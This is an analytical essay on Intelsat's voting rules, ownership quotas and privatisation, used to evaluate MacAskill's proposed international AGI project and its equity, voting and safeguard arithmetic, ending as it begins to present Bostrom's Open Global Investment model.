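The difference matters because every existing quota shrank in proportion when new members joined. Newcomers could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, so the founders would always keep at least 83 per cent of their original quotas. For the United States, 83 per cent of 61.0 is 50.6, which roughly matches the floor of 50.5 per cent that Forethought reports. Starting from 60.1, the United States could have fallen to 49.9 per cent and lost its majority.

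The minimum American share follows from the cap on newcomers' quotas, though the agreements do not state it explicitly. It held only while COMSAT kept paying. If costs rose above $200 million, any member could decline to contribute its part of the excess. Its quota would then fall, and the quotas of the members that paid instead would rise.

### Which votes a decision needed

An Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed the system. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent to have its own representative, and smaller members could combine their quotas to reach that figure. The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast could decide routine matters, and the United States had that majority by itself. The other members' only protection on such matters was the quorum rule, which required the attendance of representatives holding at least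 8.5 points in addition to the largest member's.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support. They included the choice of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the quotas of new members and COMSAT's fee as manager. Each needed a share of the vote equal to the largest member's plus 12.5 percentage points, which was 73.5 per cent at the start. The other members together had only 39 per cent, so the United States could block any of these decisions alone, although the agreements never mention an American veto.

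For four of the 14 kinds of decision (the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches), the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. The lower figure applied only to the work needed for the first satellites and basic global coverage.

| Members voting with the United States | Their combined points | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
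| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

Canada, Australia and Japan, the only founders outside Europe besides the United States, together had exactly 8.5 points. Even with their support, the United States needed at least four more points from European members to reach 12.5. After 60 days, 8.5 points were enough, so it could proceed without any European support. The negotiators seem to have chosen 8.5 to stop Europe from delaying the first system indefinitely. But the United States still needed more than one ally, since even the United Kingdom was a tenth of a point short.

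European members had to stay almost completely united to block a proposal. They held 30.5 points between them, but if the three non-European allies sided with the United States, a defection by the United Kingdom, France or West Germany alone would have been enough to pass it. Forethought notes in its survey of voting structures that the United Kingdom had insisted on the Europeans' freedom to vote separately.

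The balance could also shift as membership grew, because existing members' quotas shrank while the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 points stayed fixed. At full dilution, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only 7.1 points between them. Newcomers could have held up to 17 points and, if all of them were represented on the committee, given the United States the 12.5 it needed without European votes. The European founders could guard against this to some extent, because approving a newcomer's quota also required 12.5 points, and that threshold did not fall after 60 days.

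COMSAT's fee had no lower threshold either. This was a useful check, because COMSAT cast the American votes on the committee that supervised its work. COMSAT also needed the committee's approval to place any contract over $500,000. In practice the committee rarely voted. According to Forethought, it reached most decisions unanimously, although members presumably negotiated with the thresholds in mind.

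### What members received

Members paid twice, once to build the satellites and again for each unit of capacity they used. In return they received:

- **Satellite service.** The committee allotted capacity to the earth stations it had approved, with some regard to the quotas of the members they served.
- **A return on capital.** Charges covered running costs, the gradual repayment of each member's investment and compensation for the use of its money. Members received the last two in proportion to their quotas.
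- **A chance to win contracts.** COMSAT had to look for the best equipment at the best price. Only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time would it try to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas.
- **Technical data.** Members and their companies could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. Rocket technology was excluded.
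- **Their own earth stations.** The shared system consisted of the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Members could own and run the stations that sent and received calls, at their own expense.

The contract rule favoured experienced American manufacturers. A French company with a slightly worse bid had no claim to 6.1 per cent of the work, even though France had paid 6.1 per cent of the cost. The rule on inventions gave such companies a way to learn, but they could not use what they learned free of charge to build a rival system.

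Investors in Intelsat could also expect a return closer to interest on a loan than to a share in a large profit. The agreements promised "adequate" compensation for their capital, and the committee set the charges with costs in mind.

### Quick terms in exchange for new ones later

The two agreements took only two years to negotiate after Congress passed the 1962 act, partly because there were few parties. The American government kept the talks out of the United Nations because it expected developing countries there to demand one vote per state. COMSAT wanted to negotiate with European governments one at a time, but the 22 governments in the European Conference on Satellite Communications insisted on negotiating together. Forethought thinks this probably saved time as well.

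The other reason was that the parties postponed their hardest disagreement. The State Department suggested in its position paper that American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years of the system", while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. The department expected the Europeans to ask for assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

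The interim agreements contained those assurances. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Whatever its form, the new organisation had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all members a say in general policy. The parties aimed to have it in place by 1 January 1970.

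They missed that date by more than three years. The conference first met in February 1969, and governments did not sign a text until August 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. The interim agreements remained in force until they were replaced, so every delay prolonged the American majority. Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

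The United States also had a veto over the replacement. The new agreements could enter into force only after two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the quotas, had accepted them. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so the others could not take away its majority without its consent.

The United States gave that consent, and Forethought's account suggests why. The American government cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and so work with simpler ground stations that poor countries could afford. By 1969 Intelsat had achieved global coverage with them, so later votes mattered less. Everyone also expected the American technological lead to shrink, and a country that expected its lead to grow would have had less reason to offer the same bargain.

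### Three governing bodies from 1973

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in February 1973, turned Intelsat into a legal entity that owned the satellites itself. Each member now held an "investment share" in the organisation. The treaty divided decisions among three bodies:

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Majority needed on matters of substance | Examples of its decisions |
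|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Two thirds of those present and voting | Amendments to the treaty; confirming the Director General |
| Meeting of Signatories | The governments or telecommunications companies that had invested | One each | Two thirds of those present and voting | General rules on charges and access; the ceiling on capital |
| Board of Governors | About 20 representatives of larger investors or groups, plus up to five for regional groups of smaller ones | By use of the system, up to 40% | At least four Governors with two thirds of the votes, or all Governors except three | Budgets, contracts and new satellites |

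Summaries of these rules sometimes differ from the treaty. Forethought's 2025 report describes votes in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by usage, but the treaty gives every signatory one vote. Forethought's later survey presents a rule for ratifying amendments as the Assembly's ordinary voting rule. An amendment first needed the approval of two thirds of those voting in the Assembly. It then took effect once two thirds of the member states, holding two thirds of the investment shares, had ratified it, or once 85 per cent of the states had done so, whatever their shares. The 85 per cent rule meant that a large investor could not block a change that nearly everyone else wanted.

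Equal votes in the Meeting of Signatories gave small members some control over large sums. Intelsat could not have more than $500 million of capital outstanding or committed. The Board could exceed this limit by up to 10 per cent, but any larger increase needed the Meeting's approval. Katkin counts 85 founding nations. If all 85 signatories voted, 29 could block an increase. Since the smallest permitted investment share was 0.05 per cent, those 29 might have provided less than 1.5 per cent of the capital.

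### How the 40 per cent cap worked

The Board of Governors made most of the important commercial decisions. Each Governor's votes depended on how much the members he represented used the system. Every March, Intelsat recalculated investment shares from the charges for the previous six months instead of the fixed forecasts of 1964.

No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the Board divided any excess equally among the other Governors. If the United States had accounted for 50 per cent of use on a Board of 25, the other 24 Governors would each have received 0.42 percentage points. This would have made little difference to a member with 10 per cent, but a group of five countries with the minimum share of 0.05 per cent each would have gone from 0.25 to 0.67 per cent of the votes.

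The cap applied only to votes. In this example the United States would have paid half of the capital and received half of the returns, so its equity share would have been ten percentage points larger than its voting share. The two shares could also differ because most domestic use, such as relaying television within one country, increased a member's investment share but gave it no votes. The exception was domestic use in which the signal had to cross foreign territory, the high seas or some exceptional natural barrier.

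With its voting share at the 40 per cent cap, the United States needed another 26.7 percentage points and at least three other Governors to pass a proposal, compared with at most 12.5 points under the interim rules. It could also no longer block a proposal alone. The other Governors could not reach two-thirds without it, but a proposal also passed if all but three Governors supported it, whatever their voting shares. The United States therefore needed three others to withhold their support. The same rule prevented any three large investors from blocking a proposal that the rest of the Board supported.

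Linking shares to actual use also changed what members could gain from ownership. If total charges were $100 million, of which $30 million paid for operations and $70 million went back to investors, a member with a tenth of both use and shares would pay $10 million and receive $7 million, for a net cost of $3 million. If the Board doubled the amount returned to investors, the member would pay $17 million and receive $14 million, for the same net cost. Members whose shares matched their use therefore had little reason to argue over the rate of return. Under the fixed quotas of 1964, by contrast, a member that used less than its quota would have gained from higher charges at the expense of heavier users.

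An early investor also could not sell its stake for a large gain. When shares changed each year, members whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk, based on the satellites' original cost, less depreciation. Under the treaty, the Board had to keep the return on capital close to ordinary interest rates, with an allowance for risk. These rules suited telephone companies that mainly wanted reliable service at a fair price.

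COMSAT lost the management of the system in stages. A six-year contract from 1973 paid its costs and a fixed fee, and a Director General was to take office by the end of 1976 to supervise its work. After the contract ended in 1979, Intelsat's own management took over. This ended the awkward arrangement in which COMSAT both cast the largest vote and managed the system.

The rules for awarding contracts also changed. Intelsat had previously been required to favour countries with larger shares when bids were equally good, but now it had to choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition. Contractors normally kept ownership of their inventions. Members could use these inventions for free with Intelsat's satellites and the earth stations connected to them, or on fair terms for other purposes.

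### Why Intelsat became a private company

The 1971 agreement still described a single global system as the aim but did little to prevent rivals. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would consider whether the system might cause Intelsat "significant economic harm" but could only make a recommendation. Intelsat's near-monopoly therefore depended on high costs and on governments choosing not to license competitors.

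Both protections weakened in the 1980s. *Telecommunications* (2005), Hecker's testimony to Congress on behalf of its audit office, explains that satellites became cheaper and demand grew. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing international systems were in the American national interest. PanAmSat began launching satellites for a global system in 1988, the year the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened.

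The new competitors complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages. It had immunity from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Many of its investors were state telephone companies that also decided which satellite operators could enter their home markets, and they had a reason to favour the one they partly owned.

Intelsat's own decision-makers thought that an intergovernmental organisation was too slow to respond to a changing market, according to Hecker. The treaty also banned price discrimination, so Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for each type of service. Forethought notes that when competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. When the Cold War ended, the United States also lost much of its political reason for supporting a system that served poor countries.

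In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private corporation. The following year Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which required privatisation and made it a condition of Intelsat's licences to serve the American market. On 18 July 2001 the organisation transferred almost all of its assets and liabilities to Intelsat Ltd., a company registered in Bermuda, and its investors received shares in proportion to their investments. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's public service obligations. In January 2005 four private investors bought the company, and according to an Intelsat official, none of the original signatories kept a stake.

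## Intelsat for AGI: a 52 per cent American share

Intelsat's first members accepted an American majority because they could not build the system themselves and expected to renegotiate later. The philosopher William MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 Forethought report on Intelsat that states could build AGI on similar terms. In January 2026 MacAskill turned the idea into a plan with percentages, a voting rule and a draft treaty.

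### Why satellites might be a guide

Writers on joint AGI projects usually compare them to the Manhattan Project or CERN. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful additional comparison because people will probably use AGI mainly commercially, not for weapons or pure science. Intelsat shows that states can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and it kept its near-monopoly for more than a decade.

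MacAskill and Hadshar argue that sharing Intelsat served both the United States and its allies. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and settled for access to American technology and a say in how Intelsat was run. MacAskill and Hadshar also see the founding of a joint project as a chance to steer how a technology develops. The American government used Intelsat to get the type of satellite it preferred, and an AGI project could similarly fund beneficial uses of AI and prohibit dangerous ones.

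The paper acknowledges four differences between satellites and AGI, the first of which is the size of the benefits. It values the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do almost any kind of work. A small share of so much wealth might satisfy an ally, but countries without a share would fall much further behind than they would without a share in satellites.

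AGI would also matter far more to armed forces than satellites did. Even in Intelsat's case, American arms-export rules made it hard to obtain technical information from military systems. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving full access only to a few founders. They consider the problem manageable, which seems optimistic. Intelsat could remain civilian because armed forces set up their own satellites, but a separate military AGI programme would be the kind of rival that a joint project is supposed to prevent.

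Governments were also much more involved in early satellites than they have been in AI. The American government had a monopoly on launch rockets, whereas private companies lead AI development and own almost all the chips. A government that wanted to pool its country's AI resources would first have to buy them, regulate them or persuade their owners.

The last difference is that the United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that TSMC uses. This gives America's allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964, but it could also slow the negotiations because the allies can hold out for better terms.

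MacAskill and Hadshar left membership, voting weights, division of benefits, enforcement and control of dangerous technology to later work. They also took no position on whether a joint AGI project was desirable.

### Nine founders and a contractor

MacAskill proposed answers to most of these questions in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan work in progress, does not currently intend to pursue this line of research, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He includes them because specific proposals are easier to criticise, and because governments might have to set up a project quickly after a sudden change in political opinion.

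Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Companies and other countries could join by buying equity and accepting the rules.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, but he would encourage it to join later. He leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories.

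Members would give up frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. If the largest training runs have kept growing at the rate assumed in the discussion of MAGIC, they now use about twice that much compute, so the limit would immediately affect the leading companies but few others. A member could exceed it only with the organisation's approval and under oversight to ensure the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation could change the limit as AI improved.

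The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that its lead would be long enough for members to slow down at dangerous moments. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threefold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about nine months, and a tenfold advantage about 18 months. MacAskill accepts that larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it.

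### Dividing the equity

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The last column of the table divides that cost according to his equity shares. It assumes that states in good standing, meaning those that obey the training limit and do not attack members, pay nothing for the equity reserved for them, and that everyone else pays in proportion to their shares.

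| Owner | Equity | Can they vote? | Payment towards $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | $578 billion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes | $167 billion |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear | None |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only | $256 billion |

Under these assumptions, each investor would pay about 11 per cent more than its equity share alone would require, to cover the reserved equity. The organisation would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy some of it, which would raise more money and make the plan more attractive to business. MacAskill would give them no votes, to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments.

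He defends the American majority on the grounds that it reflects American dominance in AI. He thinks the most likely alternative is a project that the United States controls completely.

He does not specify how the other eight founders would divide their 15 per cent. If they divided it equally, each would have about 1.9 per cent, and New Zealand would owe $21 billion, roughly 8 per cent of its yearly economic output. If they divided it in proportion to economic output, New Zealand would own about 0.2 per cent, too little for a seat on the board of governors, which is open to countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment. The Netherlands would be very close to that threshold, even though the machines made by the Dutch company ASML are among the allies' best bargaining tools.

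The shares stay fixed even if populations change. A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains that AGI might make very rapid population growth possible, including growth in the number of digital citizens, so under one vote per person a country could take control by increasing its population. Under one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The note acknowledges that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate too.

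The same note plays down the loss from excluding most of the world from the vote. Moving from a dictator to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but a weaker one for excluding people, because the nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population and everyone else may want quite different things from AGI.

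### When the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought describes the plan's central idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions, which should make the project faster and more acceptable to Washington.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty lists these decisions:

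- which company develops the AGI;
- limits on the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model, release its weights or transfer intellectual property to a company;
- whether to exclude a willing applicant, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- enforcement of the rules and amendments to the treaty.

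A safety policy for AI development would also need two thirds of the votes, but the two-thirds list does not include the budget, the start of a training run or a decision to pause. Unless the safety policy covered them, the United States could decide all three alone. This is a serious gap, because MacAskill's main reason for wanting a monopoly is to give the project time to slow down. The other founders could refuse to deploy a finished model, but it is unclear whether "deploy" includes using a model inside the project to build the next one.

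The two-thirds rule also depends on which equity counts towards the total. MacAskill does not specify whether companies' equity counts even though companies cannot vote. He also gives equity to states in good standing but does not make clear whether it carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that these states' equity carries no votes.

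| Equity that counts | United States | Other founders | What the United States needs from others to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, including equity without votes | 52.0% | 15.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 23%, which companies have bought | 67.5% | 19.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | 22.4% | Nothing |
| All except the reserved 10%, with countries buying the 23% | 57.8% | 16.7% | 8.9 points |

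If all the equity counts, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67 per cent, just over the 66.7 per cent needed for a major decision. If companies had bought the whole 23 per cent and the reserved equity carried no votes, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the equity could block such a decision.

If only equity with votes counts, the same sales to companies would have the opposite effect. The United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two thirds alone. It would reach that threshold if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, or at least 12 if the reserved equity carries no votes.

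The United States might not have to wait for companies to buy equity. The organisation would sell the 23 per cent in stages, and unsold equity would presumably carry no votes. Unless the rules counted unsold equity, the United States would hold at least 67.5 per cent of the votes at the start, when members would be choosing the company and agreeing on the first constitution.

In these cases, only the separate requirement that six founders agree would restrain the United States, which would need the support of five of the other eight. The four other Five Eyes countries would not be enough. The allies could never pass anything the United States opposed, but any four founders could block a major decision. Even the four smallest economies could do so, although they would own only about 4 per cent of the equity if the allies divided their share by output.

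The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same plan. But if governments signed it as written, and only equity with votes counted, the United States could make every major decision alone, and even amend the treaty, whenever it held 67.5 per cent of the votes.

Intelsat's interim rule avoided this problem by setting the threshold at the largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points. Under a similar rule, the threshold would be 80 per cent when the United States had 67.5 per cent, so the United States would always need some support from other members. This would protect small founders less than the six-founder rule would, because one large new investor might supply all 12.5 points.

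### What members and non-members would receive

The draft treaty offers different benefits to four groups:

| Group | Profit | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Member countries | In proportion to investment, plus what states in good standing receive | Influence over decisions; the right to buy frontier chips; the benefits of good standing |
| Companies and individuals with equity | In proportion to investment | None listed |
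| Non-members in good standing | A part of the reserved 10% | Paid access to some models; trade in products made with AI; promises about sovereignty; a "fair share" of newly valuable resources |
| States not in good standing | None | None; members cut them out of all AI-related trade |

The right to buy frontier chips may be the most valuable benefit of membership. The treaty gives Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, as an example of a chip that only members could buy. Non-member states could use the project's models but would struggle to equip modern data centres of their own. The plan sets no minimum investment for a country, so a government might buy a tiny stake mainly to get the chips.

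A state is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and has not carried out cyber attacks or other aggressive acts against members. In return, members would promise not to use AI to violate the state's sovereignty.

Half of the reserved 10 per cent would go to countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. Center Forward's *International Organization Glossary* (2024) counts 193 member states in the United Nations. If all of them qualified, each would receive 0.026 per cent of the total equity from the equal half. Each would also receive 0.0625 per cent for every 100 million people in its population, assuming a world population of 8 billion. The table includes founders among the recipients, as the draft treaty seems to, and assumes that the organisation distributes a profit of $1 trillion.

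| Country | Population | Equity | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 0.93% | $9.3 billion | $6.40 |
| Singapore | 6 million | 0.030% | $300 million | $49 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.026% | $260 million | $26,000 |

The equal half would give Tuvalu several times its current yearly output. For India, $9.3 billion is about 0.2 per cent of output. The United States would receive about $1,500 per American from the same profit, although it would have paid more than half the cost. If fewer states qualified, those that did would presumably receive more.

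Most countries would care less about the profit than about the threat of exclusion from trade. If AGI could do nearly all economically useful work, "AI-related trade" might include most trade. Losing good standing would then resemble a complete embargo, and the members would decide who had lost it. An embargo on a large economy would also hurt the members' companies, which makes the threat less credible against China than against Singapore.

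### Keeping the United States from taking over the project

The United States would host half of the project's computing power. MacAskill proposes this because it makes the plan more attractive to the American government and because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries. But once the project had built AGI, the American government might seize the data centres and ignore the votes. He proposes three safeguards against this.

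The first is to put the other half of the computing power in the other founding countries. The allies would then still have their own computers after a seizure, though these would be spread across as many as eight countries.

The second is to give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The plan does not specify whether each leader could use them alone or several would have to agree. If each could act alone, New Zealand, with 0.2 per cent of the equity, could stop a trillion-dollar project. If several had to agree, the United States would have more time to disable the switches.

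MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's suggested alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would be easier for the United States to accept but much weaker. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their equity, the allies could destroy only 22 per cent of them, and the United States would keep the other 78 per cent.

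The third safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt the weights unless six founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for dividing a secret. It takes two points to determine a straight line, and six to determine a curve described by a polynomial of degree five. The project would choose a random curve of this kind that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and give each founder one other point on it. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five could learn nothing about it.

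The Five Eyes countries would be one short of the threshold for decrypting the weights. Six of the eight allies could decrypt them without the United States, but could never win a vote to release them, because decryption depends on the number of founders and voting depends on equity. American negotiators would probably notice this and might ask for a method that always required the American part.

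The method protects stored weights much better than weights in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to train or run it, and soldiers or engineers who controlled the building might then be able to copy them. Secure hardware could make this harder, but it would have to withstand attacks by the government of the country where it was installed. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

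The draft treaty keeps the geographical split but omits the kill switches and the divided weights. It puts half of the computing power in the United States and half in "a Founding Member country or countries", a phrase loose enough to include the United States again.

### Getting the United States to join

MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. The coalition would offer several benefits:

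- other countries would pay part of the cost;
- foreign researchers would be more willing to help build AGI that the United States did not completely control, and the best American researchers might be more willing to work for a government project and accept strict security;
- the United States would be first in line for advanced chips, and its partners might stop selling them to countries such as China and Russia if those were not in good standing;
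- ASML and TSMC might expand production and improve their defences against cyber attack;
- other governments would provide a check on any one person or institution that tried to take too much power.

On a $1 trillion training run, partners would save the United States $422 billion, but it would give up 48 per cent of the profit in return. If it expected enormous profits and could borrow the money, it would do better to pay for everything itself. Access to partners' chips and researchers is a stronger reason to share ownership, because the United States can't simply borrow those.

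If these offers failed, allies could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to supply them to China instead. They could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI products. Some countries might threaten cyber attacks, missile strikes on data centres or war.

Allies could also threaten to build a rival, which MacAskill compares to Airbus, the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train open-source models for anyone to use. National laboratories and companies near the frontier could then spend up to 70 per cent of their pretraining budgets on other work. The laboratory would help countries that wanted independence from American companies. Its drawback as a bargaining threat is that once the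 allies had published a frontier model, they could not withdraw it in exchange for American concessions, and the monopoly would be much harder to create.

MacAskill accepts that many of these threats are far from anything governments would consider today, but he thinks this could change if governments came to believe that AGI was close and that another country might use it to disempower them. Because his terms leave the United States in charge of most decisions, the threats might not need to be very credible.

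Withholding chips works slowly, since American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. The threat is therefore strongest years before AGI, when allies are least likely to make it. In 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar raised the possibility that the United States would already own all the chips it needed by the time allies were frightened enough to make the threat.

How much the American government would give up also depends on what it expects from AI. If it thought AI would be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost would be a relatively large part of an international project's appeal. If it expected an intelligence explosion, it might accept much higher costs, and its allies might take more extreme steps to be included. MacAskill thinks the government is more likely to hold the first view, but that an international project is more likely if it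 holds the second.

Other countries have a reason to join if the alternative is an American project, because staying out would leave them with little control over AGI and perhaps none of its benefits. This argument does not apply if several private companies are likely to build AGI at about the same time and sell it to everyone.

### Critics of the plan

One reader of MacAskill's plan called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, arguing that the United States could make most decisions alone and that the Five Eyes, with 67 per cent of the votes, could make all the others. The reader is right about the United States, but the 67 per cent belongs to all nine founders, and a major decision needs six founders, one more than the Five Eyes have. Under the draft treaty, however, the objection may understate American power, since the United States might not need even the support of the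 other four Five Eyes countries.

The treaty is explicitly temporary. Members would have to agree on a lasting arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill wants to delay the permanent rules because people will know more by then and have AGI to help them. But members might have immensely powerful systems well before the five years began, because his definition of AGI requires AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

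The draft treaty also does not specify what would happen if members missed the deadline. Amendments need two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block new terms. It might then argue that the old ones remained in force, as Intelsat's interim agreements did. The United States gave up its Intelsat majority when it expected its technological lead to shrink, but AGI could well make its lead grow. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this difficulty.

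The same reader asked why China, Europe or South America would accept such terms, and preferred that people collaborate as equals, outside governments and companies. That would be more representative, but it isn't clear how volunteers would pay for a trillion-dollar training run or stop a government from taking over the result. MacAskill admits that his group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a meaningful say.

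Another reader pointed out that the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons failed because the race it was meant to prevent had already begun, and that the United States and China already seem to be racing towards AGI. MacAskill's plan offers China good standing or membership, but little power. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent, the founders would still have 67 points, leaving China with at most about 26 per cent of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. It would have to give up its own frontier AI in exchange for profit, chips and promises it could not enforce.

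Another objection to the 2025 report was that a project with many member states could not keep its technology from spreading. The reply was that some spread would be desirable because it would reduce the concentration of power. To limit further spread, the project could restrict its membership, impose strict security on its contractors and divide the encrypted weights among the founders. Member countries would also have less reason to develop their own frontier AI. These measures would help protect the weights, but they would do less to protect research methods, which scientists can remember and take home.

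The plan also drew hostility on social media. In a February 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, host Rob Wiblin told MacAskill that some people had called it dystopian. They feared that a single American-led project without competitors would be an ideal target for a power grab. MacAskill agreed that there was a "huge tension" and called it the main worry about such a project. But he said his plan would probably replace a purely American project, which would be more dangerous. He argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five democracies are unlikely to all do so. He added that five together would be less likely than one country to write a constitution that made the AI loyal to one head of state.

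Countries do not have equal power in MacAskill's plan, so the risk that matters most is that the United States becomes authoritarian. Its government would already control every routine decision and half of the computing power. If, for illustration, each of five countries had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 0.03 per cent, but the chance that the United States would do so would still be 20 per cent. If the United States did become authoritarian, the plan's safety would depend on the six-founder rule, the kill switches and the divided weights, none of which is in the draft treaty.

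MacAskill is much less sure that an international project would be better than regulated private companies. In his written plan he tentatively favoured the international project, but in the interview he said he was agnostic and confused about which was better. Wiblin therefore summarises the plan as safer than a project run by the United States alone, but not necessarily the ideal path.

One commenter was more confident than MacAskill that sharing power among governments would reduce the danger. The commenter argued that a single company could pull ahead, and that even if several stayed level, their chief executives might all be Americans with similar political views. MacAskill's doubts have grown since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be relatively modest, and that companies would solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions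 for ordinary commercial reasons.

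## Open Global Investment: buying shares in an AGI company

If regulated companies might do better than an international project, the rest of the world could still own part of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies build AGI and that people, funds and governments everywhere buy their shares. The companies would stay under ordinary corporate law and their host country's regulations. States would not have to negotiate a treaty first, although they could add one later.

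Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already approximates Open Global Investment (OGI). Supporters could try to bring it closer to the model, or resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation. He does not favour either the version with one leading company (OGI-1) or the version with several (OGI-N). The model covers only the years before superintelligence. He is not strongly committed to it, and wrote it up mainly so that people could compare it with alternatives.

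### One listed company in the United States

Bostrom's fullest example, US-OGI-1, has a single publicly traded American company, AGI Corp. It could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The first sale of shares would spread ownership widely, with individuals around the world and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) able to buy. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would hold a significant portion. Rival governments and their citizens could also invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

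Governments could help AGI Corp get far ahead by subsidising it, cutting its taxes and restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could also buy those competitors, if the American government agreed not to enforce antitrust law. Bostrom drops these measures in the version with several companies.

He also partly separates profit from votes. His illustration has three classes of share, all of which carry a right to profit:

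| Class | Votes per share | Who might own it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | Founders and other key parties from those countries |

Suppose AGI Corp has a billion shares, each with the same right to profit. A foreign state's fund owns 200 million class A shares, and the public owns 698 million. A group of investors from countries inside the framework owns 100 million class B shares. The founders own the remaining 2 million, which could be class A or class C.

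| Holder | Equity | Votes if the founders hold class A | Votes if the founders hold class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign state's fund | 20% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| Public | 69.8% | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Class B investors | 10% | 52.6% | 25.7% |
| Founders | 0.2% | 0.1% | 51.3% |

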